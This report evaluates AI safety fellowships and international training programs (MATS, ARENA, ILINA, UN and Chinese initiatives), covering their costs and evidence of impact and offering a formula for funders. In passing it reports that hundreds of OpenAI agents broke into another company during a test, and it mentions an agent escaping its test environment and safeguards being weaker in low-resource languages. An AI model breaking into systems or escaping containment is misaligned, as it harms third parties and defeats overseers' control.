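Several programs train people closer to where they live. A Cape Town fellowship on cooperative AI (how AI agents can work together without harmful conflict) is aimed partly at researchers who struggle to get visas. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on a website where donors choose projects, puts the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, of which 46 percent is the stipend. The first group has finished, and one fellow built a test of whether AI agents know when to share private information, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The account describes the fellows' research projects but does not cover any jobs that followed.

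ILINA, a Kenyan program, combines a seminar with mentored research for recent African graduates. It sought funding for $12,000 stipends, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. ILINA's *JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invites projects that would help African policymakers govern AI. But in its appeal to donors, ILINA also cites its record of helping Africans join top fellowships and leading AI governance organizations, many of which are in Britain or the United States.

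Condor Camp in South Africa offers some of the few signs of change in participants' home country. Its report on Manifund describes a small group, apparently 25 people. Participants later founded AI safety groups at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and an outsider could check whether these groups still meet. About two people worked on evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute through a Cape Town organization. In the camp's survey, the number of participants who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier fell from 15 to 8.

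ML4Good runs about 12 bootcamps a year in different places. Its *Autumn '26 Re-application* form tells applicants to choose one in their own part of the world, so that people who live near each other can stay in touch. A typical bootcamp costs about €30,000 for 20 participants, or €1,500 each. In September 2026, the Lisbon AI Safety Hub advertised an eight-week course for students and working professionals (Mercy, 2026, *Lisbon AI Safety Hub Foundations of AI Safety Fellowship 2026*). The course is too new to have produced results. Southeast Asia also has a governance fellowship, but comparable alumni figures don't seem to be public for that region, India or Latin America.

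These costs are hard to compare because they cover different things. The stipend and computing at MATS come to $27,000 per fellow before housing, travel or staff, while the Astra stipend alone is $42,000. A comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* implies that adding one more fellow to MATS costs $20,000 to $25,000. The lower figure may be from a cheaper year, or many fellows may not use all their computing. GovAI's total spending of $11.9 million in 2025 can't be divided by its number of fellows to get a cost per fellow, because it also paid for a research staff.

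None of the large programs seems to publish the two figures most useful for judging whether they spread norms abroad, the share of fellows from outside the United States and Britain and the share who go home. ARENA lists participants' origins (Britain, the European Union, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina) but not how many came from each. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, someone living in South Africa describes resigning from a job and giving up a flat to join MATS abroad. A placement rate doesn't distinguish between fellows like this who later return home and those who stay abroad. Like other emigrants, those who stay may still influence former colleagues at home, but nobody has checked whether they do.

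### How much of the 80 percent a program can claim

People admitted to MATS are talented and already interested in AI safety, so many would probably have found work in the field without the program. In one MATS survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend.

Suppose that 80 percent of a program's alumni work in AI safety two years later, compared with 60 percent of comparable applicants it rejected. The program then raised the share of its fellows working in safety by at most about 20 percentage points. If the effect is the full 20 points, then of every 100 fellows, 60 would have worked in safety anyway, 20 do so because of the program, and 20 don't. At $27,000 per fellow, 100 fellows cost $2.7 million, or $135,000 for each additional safety worker.

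The gain to the field could be smaller still. If employers would otherwise have filled half of those 20 jobs with someone equally good, the field has gained only ten people. This is plausible. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that employers were extremely selective and that promising candidates could not get in.

No major program has published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. AI Safety Camp, a low-budget research program, has come closest by paying for an outside assessment that traced 101 participants and tried to judge whether those who went on to do more safety research would have succeeded without the camp. This method is better than asking alumni, but it still relies on a judgement about each person. ML4Good has said it will try to follow up rejected applicants from its next round.

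Limited evidence comes from a student group at Yale that is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and from which many AI safety programs grew. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* reports that the organizers knew of only about three rejected applicants who later became involved in the group, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. This may be because the fellowship made a big difference, or because people avoid a group that has turned them down. The organizers also would not have known if rejected applicants had become active elsewhere.

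MATS could make the comparison fairly easily. It put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, and many of them were probably as good as some of those it admitted, because admissions are uncertain. In three earlier rounds, a coding test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors later rated them. In the three rounds for which MATS analyzed whole applications, the applications explained only 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings. These figures somewhat understate how well selection works, because mentors rated only the people who were admitted.

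If 80 percent of the 120 people offered places and 60 percent of the 63 on the waiting list later worked in safety, the gap would be 20 points, plus or minus about 14. MATS could say that it probably had some effect, but not whether the effect was large or small. ARENA, with 26 participants, would need to combine results from many rounds.

Rejected applicants often get training later, which complicates any comparison with them. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* finds that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about a quarter, had applied before. The Lisbon hub's rejection letter, reproduced in *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, recommends other courses and invites people to try again. If many of the rejected 60 percent got their jobs through another fellowship, the 20-point gap would show only what one program adds to the others, and fellowships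 as a whole could be adding much more.

MATS's organizers also object that their main aim is to get good people into safety work sooner, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. This is a fair point, since a program that brings 80 people into the field six months early adds 40 person-years of work. Programs can test whether they have this effect by recording when each applicant got their first safety job. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 10 percent said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

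A few exceptional fellows may produce most of the benefit. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, has said that it would not exist without MATS. Comparing people near the admissions cutoff would miss such a case, because a future founder may have been well above the cutoff. But the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Averages can't settle how much the program mattered to these founders. That would take a careful history of perhaps a dozen of them, examining what the program changed for each.

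In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked what had influenced them to do so. Sixty percent named a program that its team funded among their four most important influences. University groups came first, at 25 percent, while only 2 percent named MATS and 2 percent an online AI safety course. Both programs were still new, so the low figures don't mean much. The 60 percent is also hard to interpret, because the survey left out people who joined the same groups and then went into unrelated work.

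### The missing level of evidence

Many of these results fit the four levels that biosafety trainers use to judge a course.

| Level | What AI safety programs have measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | ARENA participants rated their enjoyment 8.8 out of 10 | People can enjoy a course that changes nothing |
| Learning | Participants' ratings of themselves at ARENA, mentors' ratings at MATS | Few independent tests of skill |
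| Behavior | Where alumni work and what they publish | A job title doesn't show how someone works |
| Results | Almost nothing | Nobody knows whether AI systems are safer because of the training |

Mentors' ratings are the best evidence of learning, since mentors watch fellows work for three months. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* lists four ratings: skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. But the four mostly rise and fall together. A mentor impressed by a fellow's research apparently tends to rate their commitment highly too, so the ratings can't show whether the fellow gained one without the other.

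Results may be impossible to measure directly, because the disasters that these programs are meant to prevent have not happened. The lack of data on behavior is more surprising, because colleagues of a former fellow at an AI company would know whether the fellow reports failed tests that could delay a release. No program seems to ask them. The evaluators of the African biosafety training at least asked trainees what had changed in their laboratories.

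### A field that trains its own newcomers

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of AI safety as an epistemic community, by which they mean a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This is a looser definition than Haas's. They examined online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and research reinforce each other, and illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the books and forums its members recommend, and takes a job at an AI company. Members who reach companies, universities and policy organizations then shape what people outside the community hear about AI.

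AI safety fellowships risk encouraging uniform thinking. If the same people write the papers, choose the fellows and advise the funders, a mistake they share can last for years, because those most likely to notice it don't apply or don't get in. Admissions at MATS show how this could happen. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matches a reference ranking. The score is meant to find people who care about safety for the right reasons, which is a sensible aim when the program teaches skills that an AI company would also pay for. But an applicant from Nairobi who worries more about governments misusing AI than about losing control of it might have good reasons and still score badly.

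AI safety researchers disagree sharply on some questions, such as whether training models on human preferences has made the world safer, and MATS fellows choose among about 100 mentors with different interests. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community sustains itself but do not measure how far its members agree. Researchers could measure this by asking incoming fellows, departing fellows and outside experts the same questions about AI risk.

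One possible remedy is to make researchers check one another's work more strictly. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles for claims about safety, including independent verification and an explicit record of what remains uncertain. Some findings are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full, so the code has four levels of disclosure.

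Navaie tried out part of the underlying survey on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie, who also proposed the remedy, was the only judge of the papers. A larger study with a second judge is under way.

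Independent checks would catch a careless experiment. They would be less likely to catch a mistaken assumption if the checker had learned it on the same fellowship, so it would help to bring in people from other fields and countries. The code is still a proposal, and researchers don't yet expect one another to follow it. Fellowships could help make it a norm, because a fellow whose mentor won't submit a paper until another team has repeated the main result learns the practice by doing it.

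### Careers, beliefs or practices

Fellows do take up careers in AI safety, but it is unclear how many would have done so anyway. In a 2025 MATS survey answered by 123 alumni, they most often said the program had given them better research skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) or a reference from their mentor (21). The respondents were probably among the more successful and engaged alumni, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound. None of the common answers was about working more safely, but the survey was about careers, so alumni may not have thought to mention it.

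Changes in belief are probably smaller, because programs choose people who already hold the main beliefs. ARENA looks for applicants who are likely to work on safety rather than general AI development, and eight of its 26 participants already worked in the field or had come from another fellowship. Participants' confidence that technical safety research was the right career for them still rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. That increase could be lasting, or it could reflect enthusiasm after a good final week.

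A funder would most want to see safety practices spread abroad, but practices are the least studied. Fellows learn some, such as how to design a test of a model's abilities. GovAI also lends some of its year-long scholars to bodies such as Britain's technology ministry and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, where they can show officials how to use what they know. But most fellows finish their program among people who already care about safety. Using these practices would be harder at a company in Jakarta or São Paulo where nobody else cares about safety, and no program has reported what happens when a fellow joins one.

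## Which AI safety training abroad is worth funding

Funders have to choose among training programs without knowing what graduates achieve at an AI company in Jakarta or São Paulo. They can still write down their assumptions about each program and work out which one matters most. One useful measure is the number of institutions that change a practice, such as a company that starts testing its models for dangerous capabilities before release, or a regulator that starts asking for the test results. Counting graduates would favor the largest programs.

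### A formula for comparing programs

A funder can estimate a program's effect by multiplying five numbers:

institutions changed = people trained × share who would not have learned the practice otherwise × share in organizations that build, test or regulate advanced AI × share with authority there × chance that the organization adopts the practice

Someone has authority if they can change how colleagues work, for example by rewriting a release procedure. Each share applies only to the people left after the previous step, so the share with authority must be measured among those who learned something new. Suppose 100 engineers from AI companies take a course, half of them already know the practice it teaches, and 20 have authority. Senior engineers are more likely to know the practice already, and if all 20 do, no one both learns something new and can act on it, even though multiplying the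 overall shares gives ten people.

Suppose a funder has $1 million and is considering three programs. The first is a week-long course for 200 people that anyone can apply to. The second is ten one-year secondments, in which people work at a foreign organization while their employers at home hold their jobs. The third is the same course as the first, but invitation-only, and almost all the participants come from organizations that build, test or regulate advanced AI. All the inputs below are assumptions, since nobody has measured most of them.

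| | Open course | Secondments | Course by invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| Would not have learned otherwise | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| In relevant organizations | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| With authority there | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of adoption | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Institutions changed** | **0.3** | **1.35** | **5.4** |
| Cost per institution changed | $3.3 million | $740,000 | $185,000 |

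In the open course, 100 of the 200 people learn something they would otherwise have missed. Five of those 100 work at a relevant organization, and one of the five has authority there and a 30 percent chance of getting the practice adopted. The secondments do 4.5 times better. The year abroad helps, but most of the advantage comes from choosing people at relevant organizations. The short course does four times better than the secondments when it is filled with such people.

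Who attends can therefore matter more than how long they stay, but organizers can add a week to a course much more easily than they can persuade a company to send its head of testing.

The ranking depends on people acting on what they learn in a week. If the chance of adoption after the short course falls below 0.075, or about one in 13, the secondments rank higher. A chance that low is plausible. On the most pessimistic reading of the Johannesburg biosafety course, the average gain in good practice was about 7 percentage points, though that is a different measure from the chance of adoption.

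### Where the estimate can go wrong

People at leading AI companies probably know more than other applicants before they arrive. If 80 percent of those invited would have learned the practice elsewhere, the invitation course changes 2.2 institutions instead of 5.4. If the chance of adoption is also half what the funder assumed, the figure drops to 1.1. Both are ordinary mistakes, and together they would put the course below the secondments.

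There are also few such people to invite. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, 22 Chinese companies have signed their country's domestic commitments, and the network of government institutes has ten members. Allowing for overlap, that makes roughly 40 organizations, plus some regulators. A course that changed 5.4 of them would have changed about one in seven, so the next few courses would be unlikely to change as many.

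Training more people from the same organization does not increase the number of organizations that can change. Suppose that 180 of the 200 people come from five companies, 36 from each, and that each company's leadership has a 30 percent chance of accepting the change, whoever proposes it. Each company will almost certainly have sent somebody who is new to the practice and has authority, but the expected number of these companies that change is only about 1.5. That is barely better than the secondments, assuming the ten secondees come from ten different organizations. Some overlap is still worth paying for, because graduates with trained colleagues are more likely to keep a practice going. Three or four people from one company may be about right, but that is a guess.

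The formula also counts all institutions equally, although a developer whose models reach hundreds of millions of people matters more than a regulator with no power to stop a release. A funder could correct this by giving each institution a weight. The score also doesn't account for harm. A course can raise it while teaching skills that attackers want, so someone should check the syllabus first.

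What people do many years later is the hardest thing to include. No formula applied in 1965 would have counted the friendship between Yang Fujia and Ray Nix, which later helped connect Chinese and American laboratories. A student on an open course today may run a testing team in ten years, and it's reasonable to count some of that. But the funder should state this assumption as a number, because a vague hope of long-term influence can justify almost any program.

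### Finding out what is missing

The best kind of program depends on why an organization doesn't already follow the practice. If its staff don't know how, a course or a secondment may be enough. If they know how but lack authority, more teaching will do little, and the funder might pay for a senior post instead. If they lack money, they need equipment or salaries, as many of the African biosafety trainees did. If the organization's leaders don't want to follow the practice, the staff probably need an outside reason to give them, such as a technical standard that customers or regulators demand.

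In a paid post at home, the funder pays someone's salary at an organization in their own country. A regional institute employs specialists who serve several countries. In standards work, experts from different countries write technical documents together, which gives them personal contact and produces a text that remains after the meetings end. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), the record of a meeting on AI diplomacy, describes such standards as a "hidden power" in AI governance.

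The judgements below are reasoning from cases such as nuclear safety and biosafety, not the result of a direct comparison.

| Program | Countries building frontier models | Countries with regulators or key suppliers | Countries mainly using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondments | Valuable, but visas and trade secrets get in the way | Probably the best choice for regulators | Useful only if a suitable job is waiting |
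| Regional institutes | Little need | Useful for small neighbors that share a market | Probably the best choice |
| Short courses | Useful by invitation, for people who decide on releases | Useful just before a law takes effect | Useful for officials who buy AI systems |
| Standards work | Probably the best choice where governments distrust each other | Useful, since a regulator can make a standard compulsory | Useful if the country has a real say |
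| Paid posts at home | Little need, since companies pay far more | Useful where public salaries are low | Often necessary if anything else is to last |

The United States and China build most frontier (most capable) AI models. Their leading companies have money and skilled engineers, so a funder can add little except access to people and ideas they wouldn't otherwise encounter. Long stays abroad would pass on the most tacit knowledge but also the most dangerous skills, and both governments have made them harder. Work on standards avoids some of these problems. Chinese companies have been more willing to sign a domestic safety pledge than a foreign one, so an engineer who helps write a Chinese standard may achieve more than one who spends a year in California.

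The middle group includes countries that host a regulator foreign developers must obey and countries that supply something those developers need. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Secondments suit regulators well, because a handful of officials may write the rules for a whole market. In Brookings' 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation described bills across Latin America that require risk evaluations without explaining how to carry them out. Brazil's was an exception, with a detailed method for assessing an algorithm's impact. An official who had spent a year at a testing institute could supply that kind of detail in other countries. The case for funding training is less obvious in supplier countries. A chip company's engineers do not decide how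 anyone tests a model, so training would be more useful to the officials who set conditions on sales.

Most countries mainly use AI built elsewhere. Few of their organizations build, test or regulate advanced AI, so the formula gives almost any program there a score near zero. But a health ministry or a bank that buys AI can demand test results from the seller, and it needs someone who can interpret them. It also faces risks that foreign testers may miss. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, explains that a model's safeguards are easier to get around in some languages with little training data, so native speakers have to help write the tests.

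A regional institute could do this for several countries at once. If ten countries could each afford one evaluator, those ten people would learn little from one another in separate capitals. In one office, they could check each other's work and keep testing when somebody leaves. The institute would need a budget for salaries and computing for years after it opened, or it would end up like the containment laboratories that donors built and then abandoned.

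Jobs at home matter most in this third group. Someone who returns from London to a country with no testing jobs will probably go back to London. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests incentives for graduates to stay in the country and ways for experts who have emigrated to help from abroad.

### What the UN and China offer in 2026

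Governments are now offering training on a scale that no AI safety fellowship can match, though most of it teaches people to use or build AI. A report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", by resources such as computing power, data and skilled workers. It proposes a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion, initially for the lowest two tiers, which could move a group of countries from the lowest tier to the next in two to four years. By February 2026, Guterres had settled on a target of $3 billion, according to UN News (2026). The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* shows that in July he was still preparing recommendations for the fund.

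African governments resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but the United Nations report warns that several initiatives of this kind have not clearly identified where the money will come from. It also warns that administration and expertise may be duplicated as such announcements multiply. Other efforts have got further. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were starting a joint AI initiative in five countries in October.

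China made a more specific offer at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, and AI cooperation centers with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. If those 5,000 people resembled the ones on the imaginary open course, they would change 7.5 institutions. But Xi did not say how many places would involve safety, and many will probably be about applying AI to farming or industry.

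The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more joined soon afterward and that WAICO's leadership and governance were not yet settled in August. India's World lists Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia and South Africa among the founders, and training and technical standards among WAICO's tasks. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks that so far WAICO mostly puts existing Chinese projects under one name.

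China is also prominent in the UN's training network. CGAIG's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026) describes the network's launch in Geneva on July 5, with nearly 30 centers and organizations from 19 countries. CGAIG, a center at Fudan University in Shanghai, led the drafting of the network's operating rules. Signatories also came from Brazil, Germany, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, so the network is not simply a Chinese program.

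Some of the Chinese training does cover safety. Fudan University's announcement *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) lists modules on AI ethics and safety governance that CGAIG is developing with several partners, including SAIF, an AI safety forum. The modules are for middle-ranking and senior officials from developing countries, researchers, and people in industry. By the formula, that audience is well chosen. It is unclear whether the content is equally good, because "safety governance" could mean testing for dangerous capabilities, controlling political speech, or both.

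The United States has been withdrawing from some of this work. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes cuts to the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and the American departure from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates cybersecurity training.

A funder with a few million dollars might do better to add safety teaching to one of these programs than to start another. Suppose a government already pays to bring 500 officials together, and a funder spends $100,000 on a two-day unit about reading a model's test results. That is $200 per official, compared with $5,000 per person for the imaginary invitation course. The chance of adoption would be low after only two days, but the unit would match the course's cost per institution changed if each official were a twenty-fifth as likely as an invited participant to change one. Some funders could not work with a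 Chinese program for legal or political reasons, though the UN network may be open to them.

### Whose priorities travel

Any training program reflects its funder's view of which dangers matter. At the Brookings webinar, Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a graduate student speaking about the Pacific islands, called AI safety "a form of technological theology" that ignores present harms. Data centers use water and power that island communities need now, while researchers elsewhere worry about systems that don't exist yet. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted a definition of AI safety that covers job losses in call centers and tourism, as well as control over local data. Levy Daniel doubted that Spanish has a perfect translation of "AI safety."

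Kereopa-Yorke's dismissal of future systems has been harder to defend since July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. Loss of control is no longer only a prediction. The complaint about exclusion still holds, because nobody asked most countries whether they accept that risk or how they rank it against others.

Critics make a similar charge against Chinese programs. Basu argues that China's training and technology exports expand its material power, while its diplomacy at the UN helps legitimize state control over AI. Wherever people use a Chinese model, it might also censor talk of a right to protest. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, ties the charge more directly to training. An organization that trains officials, sets standards and builds lasting networks gradually shapes what everyone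 regards as best practice, and American and British programs work the same way.

The formula counts only organizations that build, test or regulate advanced AI, so it directs money to places that already have them. The UN's proposed fund would start with countries that have almost nothing. Both choices make sense because they serve different aims. Training engineers at a frontier developer may protect everyone from a dangerous model, while training a regional team in West Africa may protect people there from a model that works badly in their language. A funder should decide which aim it has and state it.

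One reply to the objection is that the two sets of priorities overlap more than it suggests. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the webinar about criminal groups that run large scam centers in Myanmar and Cambodia and could use AI to write more convincing messages or clone voices. Testing models for such abuse is standard AI safety work, and local investigators who know how the gangs operate would improve it. Weak safeguards in smaller languages are also a local problem with consequences elsewhere, since an attacker in any country can type a request in one of those languages.

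Governments outside the rich world have also asked for this kind of help. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a November 2026 AI safety summit in Barbados called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, especially in developing countries, and for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. In *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 谭 (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. But the summit is imperfect evidence of what poorer countries want. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* quotes Finland's minister as saying that the summit heeded a call from the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models.

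A different reply is that trainees are harder to influence than critics fear. Basu observes that developing countries attend Chinese seminars and use Chinese products without endorsing Beijing's vision of AI. That is reassuring to anyone worried about propaganda, but it should concern safety funders, because officials can also attend a safety course and change nothing.

The most practical training to fund teaches methods and lets the host country choose some of the subjects. Someone who can design a sound test for voice-cloning fraud has learned much of what they need to test for hacking. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed and interviewed experts with particular attention to Latin America. The experts ranked military use as the most severe catastrophic risk, followed by damage to society more broadly. They thought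 cooperation was most feasible on training, incident reporting and shared categories of risk, none of which requires anyone to reveal sensitive technical details. A country can use the same incident form to report a biased welfare system and an AI agent that escaped its test environment.

If the host chooses every subject, the course may leave out the danger the funder set out to reduce. The funder could reserve half the time for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and explain why. That seems more honest than hiding those subjects in a course on digital skills.

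### What a funder should measure

According to UNIN's summary of the scientific panel's work, expertise, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI matter as well as training numbers. The UN official Mehdi Snene (2026) similarly argues in *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* that the new network of training centers must produce projects with measurable results and not exist "merely for the sake of networking."

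Before a program starts, the funder should name the practice it hopes to spread and find out which of the participants' organizations already follow it. It should also record each participant's employer, position and power to change procedures. This takes perhaps an hour per person and supplies two of the formula's five numbers. To estimate what people would have learned without the program, the funder can follow a comparison group, ideally applicants who lost a lottery for the last places.

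A year later, an outside evaluator should check whether each organization has adopted the practice. For a developer, the evidence might be a dated test report, the name of the person who can stop a release, and an example of a result that changed a decision. For a regulator, it might be a test that staff ran without foreign help, followed by a letter to the company. Companies will not show all of this to an outsider, so the funder should agree on the evaluator's access with them before offering places. The evaluator should return after two or three more years, because a practice hasn't become a norm if it disappears when one trainee changes jobs.

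Funders could also pay partly by results. The United Nations report suggests this for its proposed AI fund and cites the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as countries meet agreed targets. Choosing the target is difficult. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members had no national AI strategy, and publishing one would be an easy target to verify, but many countries that have a strategy lack a clear plan for carrying it out. Paying for documents would also add to the AI governance frameworks that already exist. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN's scientific panel found more than 40 worldwide and noted that people rarely test whether they work.

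Even good measurements from one program provide little evidence, because so few institutions are likely to change. If every assumption about the ten secondments were correct and the ten outcomes were independent, the program would have a 23 percent chance of changing no institutions. The open course, though far worse on average, would have a 26 percent chance of changing at least one. A funder who judged each by a single round could easily keep the wrong one. Over ten rounds, the secondments would be expected to change 13 or 14 institutions and the open course three, a difference large enough to notice. Few funders will pay for ten rounds alone, but several could pool their results if they first agreed on what counts as a changed institution. The United Nations report proposes a platform where funders would develop common assessments of this kind.
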